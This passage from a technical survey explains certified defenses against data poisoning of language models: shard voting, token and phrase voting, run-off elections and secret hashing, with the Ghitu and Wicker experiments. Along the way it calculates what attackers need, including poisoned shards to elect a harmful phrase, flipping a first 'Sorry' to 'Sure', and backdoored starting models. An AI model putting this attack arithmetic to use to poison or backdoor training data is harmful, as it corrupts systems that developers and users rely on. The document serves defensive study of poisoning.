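| 100 | 500 | 249 | 0.498% | 0.69% |
| 250 | 200 | 99 | 0.198% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 24 | 0.048% | 0.07% |
| 2,500 | 20 | 9 | 0.018% | 0.03% |

With many shards, random placement raises the tolerable amount of poison by only about 39% over the worst case, whatever the shard size. Randomly placed poison touches half of the shards when $q$ is about $0.69/m$, while the worst-case limit is about $0.5/m$. With 500 shards, 300 randomly placed poisoned examples touch about 226 of them, and the chance that they touch more than 249 is far below one in a thousand. Four hundred such examples will almost certainly touch more than half of the shards.

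To get even this benefit, the developer has to stop the attacker from choosing which shard an example goes to. Assigning images to shards by the sum of their pixel values makes that choice easy in principle. Wang and Feizi instead multiply each pixel by a randomly chosen weight before adding, then take the remainder after dividing by a prime number larger than $2^{48}$. They do this with two independent sets of weights. The probability that any two of their 1.28 million images share both values is about $10^{-17}$. If the developer draws the weights after collecting the data and keeps them secret, an attacker can't compute in advance where an example will go. A secret hash for text would work the same way.

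Like the certificates, these figures count a shard as lost as soon as it contains one poisoned example, though real attacks usually need more.

### Learning from batches that may be bad

A certificate for a vote covers only which option wins. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studies how accurately any method could learn the probabilities themselves from data that arrives in batches, some of them malicious. Its motivating example is a phone keyboard company that wants to know which words tend to follow a given phrase. Each user types too little to reveal this, and some may type nonsense to embarrass the company.

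In their model, each honest user supplies a batch of $m$ independent samples. Honest users may differ a little, so each draws from a distribution within a total variation distance $\eta$ of the target. A fraction $\epsilon$ of the batches is bad and may contain anything, even samples that the attacker chose after seeing all the honest ones. Qiao and Valiant add up the differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all outcomes and prove that no method can, with probability greater than one half, keep this error below

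$$2\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2m}},$$

even with infinitely many batches.

Suppose a context has two possible next tokens, "water" and "warm", each batch has 100 samples, 10% of the batches are bad, and honest users do not differ. The minimum error is then $0.1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.007. The proof compares two possible truths, in which the probability of "water" is either 49.65% or 50.35%. An honest batch contains about 50 instances of "water", but this count typically varies by 5 from batch to batch, which hides the average difference of 0.7 between the two truths. The attacker can fill the bad batches so that the whole collection looks the same under either truth. Any estimate must then be wrong by at least 0.35 percentage points for each token in one of the two cases.

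Larger batches help because the share of "water" varies less from one honest batch to the next, which makes a false shift easier to see. With 2,500 samples per batch, the minimum error falls to about 0.0014. Collecting more batches does not help, because the number of bad ones grows in proportion.

This seems to favour large shards, the opposite of the rule for votes, because Qiao and Valiant hold the fraction of bad batches fixed. That assumption suits an attacker who controls some of the sources. But an attacker who can poison a fixed number of examples, each in a different batch, spoils a larger fraction of the batches when there are fewer of them. With 50,000 examples, two poisoned ones spoil 0.4% of the batches if each batch holds 100 examples, but 10% if each holds 2,500. The formula then gives a minimum error five times higher for the larger batches.

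Qiao and Valiant also describe a method whose error is within a constant factor of the minimum when fewer than one batch in 900 is bad. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, which makes it far from practical for text, where a vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens. The constant is also so large that, by the figures in the proof, the method is guaranteed to do better than pooling all the data only if batches have more than 14,400 samples.

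*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) describes finding an efficient algorithm as the problem Qiao and Valiant left open. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), a later estimator needs at least on the order of $n/\epsilon^2$ batches, where $n$ is now the number of possible outcomes. With 50,000 possible tokens and 10% bad batches, that is about five million batches.

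The result applies only partly to language models, because it directly covers one fixed context at a time, such as the words "Dissolve the copper sulfate in". Few of a shard's 2,500 examples may be relevant to that context. If none contains the phrase, the shard model has to generalize from other sentences, which the theorem does not cover. Voting uses only each shard model's most probable token, so a shift of 0.35 points matters only when the top tokens are nearly tied. The shift could matter more for methods that combine the probabilities directly.

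### What one poisoned example can reach

So far, each example has been assigned to a shard by its hash. The developer can also split the data by source, by time or by words, or let the training sets overlap. These choices change how many training sets a single poisoned example can reach and the unit in which the guarantee is measured. In the table, $S$ is the number of shards or groups, and the last column assumes a unanimous vote.

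| Split by | What one poisoned example can reach | What the vote tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | One shard, or two if it replaces an existing example | Just under $S/2$ insertions or deletions |
| Source | The shard of its source | Just under half of the sources, with any number of bad examples in each |
| Time | The shard of its period | An attack confined to just under half of the periods |
| Words | One group for each trigger word, but every group through a changed label | Trigger words that fall in just under half of the groups |
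| Overlapping groups | $d$ of the $Sd$ models | Just under $S/2$ insertions or deletions |

If the developer splits the data by source, the sources determine the number and size of the shards. Data from different vendors also differs for reasons other than poisoning. Hashing spreads these differences evenly across the shards, whereas splitting by vendor makes the models disagree. In Qiao and Valiant's bound, these differences appear as the term $2\eta$, which doesn't shrink with larger batches.

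Splitting the data by time can limit the effect of a short attack. Wang and Feizi mention Temporal Aggregation, which trains models on data from different time frames and gives a guarantee against attacks that start too late or do not last long enough. Suppose a developer makes one shard for each of the last 30 months. An attacker who floods the web with false pages for five months controls at most six shards (five, if the attack begins on the first of a month), however many pages the attacker publishes. The dates must be reliable, because an attacker who can backdate pages can reach every shard. The method also handles recent news poorly, since only the latest shards contain a fact from last month and the models trained on older shards will outvote the models trained on those.

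A guarantee that holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples is weak against backdoors, which usually appear in many training examples. If 3% of 50,000 examples contain a trigger phrase, 1,500 are poisoned, six times as many as even 500 shards can tolerate. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem for text classifiers by splitting every training sentence into groups of words.

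TextGuard uses a hash of each word to assign it to a group, so the same word always goes to the same group. With three groups, it splits a film review into three fragments, each with the full review's label, and trains a separate classifier on each group's fragments. It splits a new review the same way, and the three classifiers then vote. If the trigger is the meaningless word "cf", it reaches only one classifier, however many training examples contain it. TextGuard also sorts the words within each fragment into a fixed order, so an attacker can't use an unusual sentence structure as the trigger.

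Splitting the input also keeps the trigger away from the clean models. The classifiers for the other groups receive the same words with or without the trigger, so it can't change their votes.

The guarantee is about trigger words, however. Each fragment inherits its example's label, so a wrong label still reaches every group. On a standard set of film reviews, one attack that left the labels correct succeeded 17.54% of the time against TextGuard and more than 90% of the time against the other defenses that Pei and colleagues tested.

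This seems unlikely to work for generated text. A classifier can often recognize a favourable review from a few words in any order, but a model trained only on such fragments can't write a sentence.

Overlapping training sets let an attacker affect more models with each poisoned example, but they can still improve the guarantee. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the data into $Sd$ small shards instead of $S$ large ones. They include each small shard in the training sets of $d$ different models, and each model trains on $d$ small shards.

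With $S = 20$ and $d = 4$, 50,000 examples make 80 small shards of 625. Each of the 80 models trains on 2,500 examples, as many as in the ordinary scheme with 20 shards. One poisoned example can affect 4 of the 80 models, which is the same share of the votes as 1 of 20 in the ordinary scheme.

The improvement comes from how the proof counts the damage. The ordinary proof always assumes the worst case, which here would be a loss of 8 votes from the lead. Finite Aggregation uses the actual votes of the four affected models. If three of them chose the winner and one already chose the runner-up, an attacker who controls all four can take only 6 votes from the lead. For an attacker with several poisoned examples, the proof adds up the damage from the small shards where it would be greatest.

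The method helps only when some models disagree. When the vote is unanimous, an attacker can still turn every model from the winner to another option, so the limit remains just under $S/2$. Wang and colleagues increased the share of test images with a correct, certified answer by at most 3.05 percentage points on digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. The method also requires the developer to train and run $d$ times as many models.

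Other methods draw the overlapping training sets at random. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the ordinary scheme certified correct answers for more than 46% of CIFAR-10 images against ten poisoned examples, while random selection certified fewer than 40%. With random selection, each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, and these errors accumulate as the system answers more questions.

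### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Splitting the pretraining data would give the broadest protection, because each shard model would learn everything from its own part of the data. But each part would have to be large enough to teach a model the language and a great deal about the world. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, the developer would have to train 501 models from scratch. Dividing the text that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model into 501 shards would leave each shard with less than a twentieth of what their smallest model trained on.

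Fine-tuning needs far less data because the starting model can already write. Ghitu and Wicker used 500 shards of 100 examples each to teach a one-billion-parameter model to choose software tools. The vote was correct in 67% of test cases, compared with 40% for the starting model.

When shards are too small, image classifiers trained from scratch disagree with each other, which shrinks the winning answer's lead in the vote. Language models fine-tuned from a shared starting model instead stay close to that model, and therefore to each other. In the extreme case, 20 shards with no data give 20 identical models, whose unanimous vote gets the largest possible certificate even though they learned nothing from fine-tuning.

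Ghitu and Wicker saw a milder version of this when they fine-tuned models on human preferences with 20 shards. Some later parts of the responses were harder to change than the opening, though they had expected the opposite. Reading the responses, they saw that the shard models often agreed because they fell back on stock apologies and refusals. They add that less data per shard strengthens this effect. Each shard model also took only 250 training steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model trained on all the data.

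A large certified radius is therefore poor evidence that the shards are big enough. The developer also has to check how much the vote improves on the starting model, and whether a single model fine-tuned on all the data would do much better.

### The starting model as a common point of failure

If an attacker plants a backdoor in the starting model, every shard model begins with it. Fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor, but if it doesn't, all 20 models may choose the attacker's token when the trigger appears. The certificate would correctly guarantee that changing nine fine-tuning examples could not alter this answer. Adding shards would raise that number without changing the answer.

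Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Pei and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can't tamper with a trained model, though they consider such attacks increasingly important. Shared training settings can also be a weak point. If the developer chooses the learning rate by testing on the full, possibly poisoned dataset, one bad example could in principle change it and affect every model.

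The developer could reduce this risk by using several starting models. If 20 shards are split evenly among five starting models, a bad starting model affects only four votes. A unanimous vote tolerates nine bad votes, which is enough for two bad starting models and one poisoned shard among the rest.

This helps only if the starting models fail independently. Different companies train on much of the same public web text, so one set of poisoned pages could plant the same backdoor in several of their models. Their models may also tokenize text differently, in which case the developer would need another way to compare their votes.

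## Voting on tokens and phrases: how the guarantee is computed

The proof for classifiers already covers the first token of a response. Extending it to later tokens requires accounting for how they depend on the text before them.

### One token at a time

Ghitu and Wicker handle the dependence by having all the shard models continue the same text. Each of the $S$ models receives the prompt and votes for one token. The system appends the token with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed rule, and passes the longer text to every model, including those that voted for a different token. It repeats this until the end-of-response token wins the vote.

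In the laboratory example, 18 of 20 models might vote for "Add" and two for "Pipette". All 20 then receive "Add" as the start of the response and vote on what comes next. Because all the models continue the same text, the system can still compare their votes after they disagree.

The proof that such a response is stable is by induction on the tokens. Suppose that, when the system is trained on the current dataset, the winning token leads by at least $2k+1$ votes at every position, including the end. If the system is instead trained on any other dataset within $k$ changes of this one, at most $k$ of the shard models differ.

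- At the first position, the models in both systems receive the same prompt. At most $k$ votes differ, so the lead shrinks by at most $2k$ and the same token wins.
- If both systems have written the same first $i$ tokens, their models receive the same text at the next position. Again at most $k$ votes differ, so the next token is the same too.

Repeating the second step extends the result to the end of the response. The models also vote on where to stop, so the length is the same too.

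If $d_i$ is the lead at position $i$, the number of poisoned shards that the whole response tolerates is

$$k = \min_i \left\lfloor \frac{d_i-1}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

Three tokens with leads of 16, 10 and 4 votes tolerate 7, 4 and 1 poisoned shards, so together they tolerate 1, the smallest of the three. Apart from ties, no higher guarantee is possible under the proof's assumptions. If the third vote was 11 to 7, an attacker with two poisoned shards could leave the first two tokens unchanged and make the third vote 9 to 9, which changes the token if the tie rule favours the rival.

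Ghitu and Wicker justify the same minimum with a short proof that changing the weakest token is enough to change the response. The induction also shows that no smaller attack works, including one that changes an early token to make a later one easier to change. It also holds for other voting rules, provided each position has its own certificate for a fixed preceding text.

### How length weakens the guarantee

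An attacker who poisons four shards has four votes on every token, however long the response is. The proof already covers an attacker who uses the same four shards at every position.

Longer responses are harder to certify because they give the attacker more chances to find a close vote. If each position had a 2% chance of a lead too small for the chosen $k$, independently of the others, a response of 10 tokens would have an 82% chance of being certified, and one of 100 tokens a 13% chance. In practice, close votes are likely where several continuations are reasonable, as at the start of a sentence, and much less likely in the middle of a name such as "copper sulfate".

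One changed token can do a lot of damage, because the clean models then continue the attacker's text. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and 11 of 20 models vote to begin with "Sorry" while nine vote for "Sure". Two poisoned shards can reverse this result. All 20 models then continue from "Sure", and the 18 clean ones may well choose "I can help", since that usually comes next. The attacker may therefore need no poisoned votes after the first word.

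The guarantee still holds for the part of a response before the first close vote. If the first eight tokens each have a lead of at least 9 and the ninth has a lead of 2, four poisoned shards cannot change the first eight. Ghitu and Wicker use the average length of this protected opening as one of their measures.

### The cost of electing a particular token

Validity depends on how many shards an attacker must poison to make one particular token win. The lead alone does not determine that number, so Ghitu and Wicker compute it with an algorithm called Targeted Partition Aggregation.

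The result can be derived directly. Let $V_c$ be the number of votes for token $c$, and $v_t$ the number for the target token $t$. An attacker with $x$ poisoned shards does best by choosing shards whose models voted for rivals and making them vote for the target. The target then has $v_t+x$ votes, and every rival must end up with at most $v_t+x-1$. The attacker can take only $x$ votes from the rivals altogether, so the cost is the smallest $x$ for which

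$$\sum_{c \ne t} \max\big(0,\; V_c-(v_t+x-1)\big) \le x .$$

If ties favour the target, a rival can keep one more vote, and the $-1$ disappears. As $x$ grows, the left side falls or stays the same while the right side rises, so a program can try $x = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ until the condition holds.

Take 20 shard models that cast 12 votes for one token, 7 for another and 1 for the target. The winner's lead is 5, so changing the winner takes three poisoned shards. Electing the target takes seven:

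| Poisoned shards | Target's new total | Most votes a rival can keep | Votes to take from the rivals | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 + 3 = 11 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 + 2 = 9 | No |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 + 1 = 7 | No |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Yes |

With six poisoned shards the attacker can reach a count of 6, 7 and 7, so six are enough if ties favour the target.

Ghitu and Wicker describe the same attack as a cascade. The attacker first moves votes from the leading token to the target until the leader is level with the second token, then takes votes from both until they are level with the third, and so on. In the example, moving five votes leaves the leader, the second token and the target with 7, 7 and 6 votes, and moving two more leaves them with 6, 6 and 8.

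This description follows the target's running total, which includes votes it had before the attack. Those votes don't count toward the number of shards the attacker must poison. Suppose the votes are 10, 8 and 2, and the target is the option with 8. Moving two votes from the leader to the target makes the count 8, 10 and 2. The target finishes with ten votes, but the attack took only two poisoned shards. A program that also counted the eight original votes would greatly overstate the guarantee. Checking small cases like this against the formula, or by trying every possible attack, is a good test of any implementation.

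Validity still depends on agreement among the shard models, though less than stability does. If $m$ harmless tokens share the votes equally and the target has none, an attacker must poison about $S/(m+1)$ shards to elect the target. With 20 shards and ties that favour the target, the attacker must poison ten shards when the models all vote for one token, seven when they split evenly between two, and four when they split evenly among four. Changing the winner takes ten poisoned shards in the first case, but at most one in the other two.

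All these figures assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a shard's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues argue in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that treating the shard models as black boxes makes the guarantees too conservative. Their framework, EnsembleCert, addresses attacks that change training labels. If a developer could prove that controlling any one shard's vote takes at least 12 poisoned examples, an attack that needs seven shards would need at least 84 examples instead of 7.

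### From one token to an exact phrase

For a harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker's validity check computes values $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the amount of poisoning needed at each position to make the phrase's next token win the vote. They take the lowest value as the phrase's radius, which is cautious. For an exact phrase, the developer can use the highest.

The reason is that the attacker poisons the training data before the response begins, so the same poisoned shards have to win every vote. If the system writes the whole phrase directly after the prompt, then at each position $i$ it had the earlier tokens of the phrase in front of it and chose the next one. This requires at least $r_i$ poisoned shards. It holds for every position, including the most expensive, so the attack needs at least

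$$\max_i r_i$$

poisoned shards.

Suppose an attacker must poison 2, 3, 0 and 9 shards, respectively, to make the models vote for each word of "mix bleach with ammonia". "With" requires no poisoning because the models already vote for it after "mix bleach". The phrase has no protection if the guarantee uses the lowest number, but no attack on eight shards can produce it if the guarantee uses the highest. The two numbers would often be this far apart, because most sentences contain a word that is almost certain to follow from the words before it.

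Adding a token to a response can therefore lower its stability guarantee but never raise it. For a harmful phrase, an extra token can raise this bound on the amount of poisoning needed to produce the phrase, but never lower it.

The true cost can be higher still, because the shards that help the attacker at one position may be useless at another. Consider seven shards and a two-token phrase, with ties going against the target:

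| Position | Shards that vote for the main rival | Shards that vote for the target | Shards that vote for other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 |
| Second | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 3, 7 |

Assume that the votes in the last column all go to different tokens. The attacker can win the first position by poisoning one of shards 1, 2 or 3, and the second by poisoning one of shards 4, 5 or 6. Neither position needs more than one poisoned shard, but no single shard works at both, so the attacker needs two to win the phrase. Finding the exact number for a longer phrase means searching for the smallest set of shards that can win every vote.

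The lowest per-token bound supports a stricter guarantee that no token of the phrase can win at its position, even when the preceding tokens are already there. This could matter if a fragment of the phrase is harmful by itself. When Ghitu and Wicker test whether a model would finish a harmful text that it has already begun, the attacker has to win only the remaining positions, so the overall bound is the highest per-token bound among those. For example, once the model has written "mix bleach with ammonia", the vote on "ammonia", which was the hardest for the attacker to win, no longer counts, and the guarantee depends only on the tokens that follow.

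### Voting on whole phrases

Voting on every token makes the system slow, because no model can start on the next token until all of them have voted on the current one. Ghitu and Wicker consider the hardware overhead too large for real-time responses when there are many shards, such as the 500 used in one of their experiments.

Their alternative is to vote on phrases of $m$ tokens. Starting from the shared text, each shard model writes $m$ tokens by itself, and the system treats each distinct phrase as one option:

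$$F(x) = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}\big[f_s(x)[1\!:\!m]=y\big],$$

where $f_s(x)[1\!:\!m]$ is the phrase written by shard model $s$. The system appends the winner and gives all the models the longer text. With phrases of five tokens, a 100-token response needs 20 rounds. The induction proof works as before, with "phrase" in place of "token", and so does the calculation for a target.

Voting on phrases can give a stronger guarantee than voting on tokens, depending on how the models disagree. Suppose 11 of 20 models begin a sentence with "You" and then write the same five tokens, while the other nine begin with "To" and each continue differently. In a vote on the first token, "You" leads by only 2, and one poisoned shard could produce a tie. In a vote on phrases, the winner has 11 votes and each rival has one, so four poisoned shards could not change the result.

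The reverse happens when the models make small, scattered departures from a common answer. Suppose 20 models choose tokens at five positions. At each position, 16 agree and the other four each choose a different token, and each model dissents only once. Token voting gives a lead of 15 at each position, enough to tolerate seven poisoned shards, because each dissenting model continues from the shared text after the vote. In phrase voting, the 20 models produce 20 different phrases, so the lead is zero.

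Longer phrases make this more likely. If each of 20 shard models independently had a 90% chance of choosing the most common token at each step, about 12 of them (59%) would vote for the same five-token phrase, but only two or three (12%) would vote for the same 20-token phrase. Ghitu and Wicker suggest phrases of 5 to 20 tokens.

At most $S$ phrases receive votes, and all the others take the same number of poisoned shards to elect, so the calculation isn't difficult even though the number of possible phrases is enormous. If three phrases receive 12, 7 and 1 votes, electing any phrase that received none takes seven poisoned shards. The developer doesn't have to list those phrases in advance, so at this one position the guarantee covers paraphrases of the harmful text. But an attacker could elect the second phrase with only three poisoned shards, and the models would then continue from a different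 text with different votes.

#### What phrase voting saves

For validity, Ghitu and Wicker prompt each shard model again at every token of the harmful text. Testing a 60-token text with 20 shards takes 1,200 prompts, or 240 with five-token phrases. The phrases save less computation than these counts suggest, because each model generates five tokens per prompt. A developer could check the individual tokens with less computation, because the harmful text is known in advance and most current language models can compute their predictions at every position of a given text in one pass. Each shard model would then have to process the text only once.

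Phrase voting saved no computation for stability in their experiments. In an appendix, they explain that each shard model generated its answer to a prompt only once and that they stored the results. If they counted votes from these stored answers, each model was continuing its own text rather than a shared one. A certificate would still be valid at each position, because a model whose shard was not altered writes the same answer whatever the other models do. But the winning tokens might not form a sentence. If eight models write "Use bleach and water", six write "Never mix bleach with" and six write "Don't mix bleach with", the most common words at the four positions are "Use mix bleach with", which is ungrammatical and has lost the warning.

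### A run-off between the top two

Choosing the token with the most votes ignores how models that voted for other tokens rank the leading candidates. Of 20 models, nine might vote for "You", six for "For" and five for five other words. "You" leads by three votes, so the guarantee covers only one poisoned shard, even if the other five models all rank "You" above "For".

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those preferences by voting in two rounds. The first round is an ordinary vote, and the two most popular options advance. In the second, each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. A language model already computes a score for every token, so the second round requires no further training or extra runs of the model. In the example, "You" wins the second round by 14 votes to 6.

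The lead of 8 doesn't directly give a certificate, because an attacker can now interfere in either round. Rezaei and colleagues distinguish three ways to defeat the winner. The example shows how much poisoning each would require, assuming that ties go to "You" and that "You" would beat each of the five less popular words by 15 to 5.

The attacker would need five shards to make "For" win the second round. With four, the vote is tied at 10 to 10 and "You" still wins.

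The attacker could also keep "You" out of the second round by getting two other words ahead of it in the first. The pair that needs the fewest shards is "For" and one of the words with a single vote, such as "To", and this also takes five. The attacker moves four votes from "You" to "To" and one from "You" to "For", leaving "You" with 4, "To" with 5 and "For" with 7.

Finally, the attacker could replace "For" with a word that does better against "You". Getting "To" past "For" takes three poisoned shards, and beating "You" in the second round takes six. The same shards can take part in both rounds, so the bound is the larger number, six, not their sum. For the same reason, the highest number of poisoned shards needed for any one token in a harmful phrase is a valid bound for the phrase.

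The cheapest attack takes five shards, so the run-off tolerates four poisoned shards where the ordinary vote tolerated one. For the attack that keeps the winner out of the second round, Rezaei and colleagues compute the cost recursively. Let $i$ and $j$ be the numbers of votes by which two rivals trail the winner, with an extra vote where a tie would go to the winner. As long as both are at least 2, one poisoned shard can close one gap by 2 and the other by 1, so the cost is

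$$C(i,j) = 1+\min\{C(i-1,j-2),\; C(i-2,j-1)\}.$$

Once either gap is 1 or less, the number of changes still needed is half the larger gap, rounded up. For the example's gaps of 4 and 9, the total is five.

The proof for the third attack already bounds what it would take for one chosen rival to reach the second round and win it. Targeted Partition Aggregation gives a similar bound for the ordinary vote, but its formula doesn't apply to a run-off.

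Run-offs help most when many votes are scattered over options with no chance of winning, which is common in text because a sentence can begin in many ways. They can't help when the models are evenly divided between the top two options. Nor can they raise the limit on how many poisoned shards the guarantee can tolerate, which is just under half of the total.

On the image datasets that Levine and Feizi used, the run-off increased the share of test images with a correct, certified answer by up to 4.73 percentage points on handwritten digits, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on traffic signs. The gains were largest against attackers with large budgets. The run-off sometimes did slightly worse against small budgets, because it also counts the preferences of models that are unsure about the image.

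Rezaei and colleagues also trained several models on each shard, with different random seeds, and averaged their scores before the vote. The proof still holds because inserting or deleting one example can affect only one shard's vote. With 50 shards, 32 models per shard and a run-off, they certified correct answers for 47.61% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 such insertions or deletions. Finite Aggregation, the scheme with overlapping training sets, certified 19.93% with the same number of models.

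The run-off explains little of this difference, because it added at most 3.70 points on CIFAR-10 over an ordinary vote among the same averaged models. Most of the gain seems to come from the averaging, which made each shard's vote less dependent on chance in training. However, the result with 16 models per shard was only 27.47%, and on traffic signs going from 16 to 32 models made almost no difference, so other tasks may not show gains of this size. For a language model, using 32 models per shard would also multiply the computation for every response by 32.

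### Votes that involve chance

The proofs assume that an untouched shard model always casts the same vote given the same text. But language models often choose tokens at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature $\tau$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always chooses the most probable token.

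Ghitu and Wicker used a temperature of 0.25 in their stability experiments and 0.15 in their validity experiments. If a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, it outputs the first about 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.25 and 94% of the time at 0.15. A model trained on the same data can therefore vote differently in two runs.

Random sampling undermines the comparison at the centre of the proof. Two systems that differ in $k$ shards may differ in more than $k$ votes, because some of the clean models may draw different tokens by chance. It also becomes unclear what stability means, since a system that can give several responses to the same prompt has no single response for the attacker to change.

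The developer can restore the proof by fixing the random numbers. For each vote, the system can compute the model's random number from a secret key, the prompt, the shard's index and the position in the response. An untouched model then always votes the same way on the same text, and the certificate shows that clean data would have led to the same response with the same random numbers. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows those numbers. If the user asks for a new response with new random numbers, the leads may change and the system has to compute a new certificate.

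Seeding the program once at the start may not be enough. If all the shard models draw random numbers from one shared sequence while they write phrases, a poisoned model that stops early uses fewer numbers, and every model after it receives different ones. One poisoned shard could therefore change all the later votes. Rounding errors can cause a similar problem. The same model may compute slightly different scores depending on how many prompts the hardware processes together, which can change its vote when two tokens are almost equally probable.

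Random sampling can shrink the winning token's lead even when the models agree and the random numbers are fixed. For example, 20 identical models might each give one token a probability of 60% and another 40%. If each model chooses its most probable token, the vote is unanimous and tolerates nine poisoned shards. If each draws independently at a temperature of 0.25, a typical result is 17 to 3, which tolerates six. At a temperature of 1, it is 12 to 8, which tolerates one.

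*Hot PATE* (2023), a privacy paper, compares independent and coordinated ensembles for text generation at a temperature of 1, where each model votes for one token per step. One way to coordinate the votes is to draw a random number for every token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution and share these numbers among all the models. Each model divides each token's number by the probability it assigns to that token, then votes for the token with the smallest result. Over many draws, a model still chooses each token as often as its probability implies, but models with identical probabilities always choose the same token, and models with similar probabilities usually do.

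With shared numbers, the 20 identical models vote 20 to 0 for the first token in about 60% of draws and 20 to 0 for the second in the rest. In either case, poisoning up to nine shards can't change the winning token. The proof still applies because the shared numbers don't depend on the training data, so poisoning one shard can't change how another shard's model votes on the same text.

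## What the voting guarantees achieved in experiments

Ghitu and Wicker tested these guarantees on two tasks. In one, a model chooses a software tool for a user's request, which is close to classification. In the other, models trained on human preferences write free text. The guarantees were far stronger for choosing tools.

### Choosing a tool

An AI agent acts by calling software tools, such as a calendar or a payment service. Ghitu and Wicker took the 50,000 examples for the top 150 tools in Toucan, a dataset of tool use, and split them into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters, on each shard using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. An attack succeeds if it produces any valid call other than the correct one.

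They also tried a cheaper version, in which they trained only the last three layers of each model.

| System | Accuracy | Median radius | Time per request on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no fine-tuning | 40% | not affected by fine-tuning data | 0.3 s |
| 500 shard models, all layers trained | 67% | 249 | 150 s |
| 500 shard models, last three layers trained | 54% | 163 | about 25 s |

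A median radius of 249 means that for at least half of the test requests, an attacker has to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. A unanimous vote of 500 models gives a radius of about 250, so almost all the models typically chose the same tool.

However, 500 models can agree on the wrong tool, and the vote was wrong on a third of the requests. Ghitu and Wicker report accuracy and radius separately, so it isn't clear how often an answer was both correct and well protected. If at least half of the requests have a radius of 249 or more, and 67% get the right tool, the share with both is between 17% and 67%.

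The defense guarantees more correct answers than skipping the fine-tuning only if the share of answers that are both correct and certified exceeds 40%, the starting model's accuracy. Poisoned fine-tuning data can't lower that accuracy, because the starting model never trains on it. The published figures don't show whether the share exceeds 40% against 248 poisoned examples. The comparison is more favourable for smaller attacks, because the share rises towards 67% as the number of poisoned examples falls.

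The models' agreement seems to come from learning. Training only three layers produced less agreement and lower accuracy than training all of them. If the models agreed mainly because they had changed little from their shared starting model, training fewer layers should have produced more agreement.

The test is also easier than many real uses of tools because a response counts as correct if it calls the right tool. A payment tool, for example, also needs an amount and an account number, and there are far more than 150 possible account numbers.

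The response is slow because each shard has its own model, and running 500 models one after another takes 500 times as long as running one. Running them in parallel brings the time back to 0.3 seconds, as Ghitu and Wicker point out, but the developer then needs enough hardware to run all 500 at once. Training only the last three layers reduces the computation because the first 13 are identical in every model, so the system can compute them once per request. Training was a much smaller obstacle, since the whole set of models took less than two hours to train and deploy on a single GPU.

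A proof that needed fewer shards would reduce the compute needed to run the defense. Mohgaonkar and colleagues achieved this for image classifiers when an attacker can change labels but not images. For each shard, they calculate how many labels the attacker must change to switch that shard's model to each of the other classes. They then find the combination of switches that changes the vote with the fewest changed labels. On CIFAR-10, ten shards certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 shards certified under the usual assumption that one changed label is enough to control a model. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, and the existing alternative for ordinary networks gives very loose bounds. Applying the idea to a language model fine-tuned on text would require a new way to measure how much poison each shard's model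 can withstand.

### Writing free text

For the second task, Ghitu and Wicker used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. They split it into 20 shards and fine-tuned three small models (OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B) on each shard. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

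The table gives the share of prompts for which $k$ poisoned examples cannot change the first token of the response, and the average number of opening tokens they cannot change. The values of $k$ stop at nine because ten poisoned shards could turn a unanimous vote of 20 into a tie.

| Model | Voting rule | First token safe, $k=1$ | First token safe, $k=9$ | Safe tokens, $k=1$ | Safe tokens, $k=5$ | Safe tokens, $k=9$ |
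|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain | 94.64% | 45.54% | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 62.01% | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain | 86.30% | 9.60% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 42.41% | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain | 91.81% | 22.54% | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 53.86% | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

These guarantees cover very short stretches of text. Six tokens is about the length of "I'm sorry, but I". The eight-token guarantee in Ghitu and Wicker's abstract requires a run-off and holds against only one poisoned example.

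With nine poisoned examples, plain voting rarely protects anything after the first token. The first token is safe only if all 20 models chose it, or 19 if the tie rule helps, and this was true for 46% of the OLMo prompts. Those first tokens account for 0.46 of the average of 0.50 protected tokens per prompt. Later tokens account for the other 0.04, so at most about one in ten protected first tokens can be followed by a protected second token.

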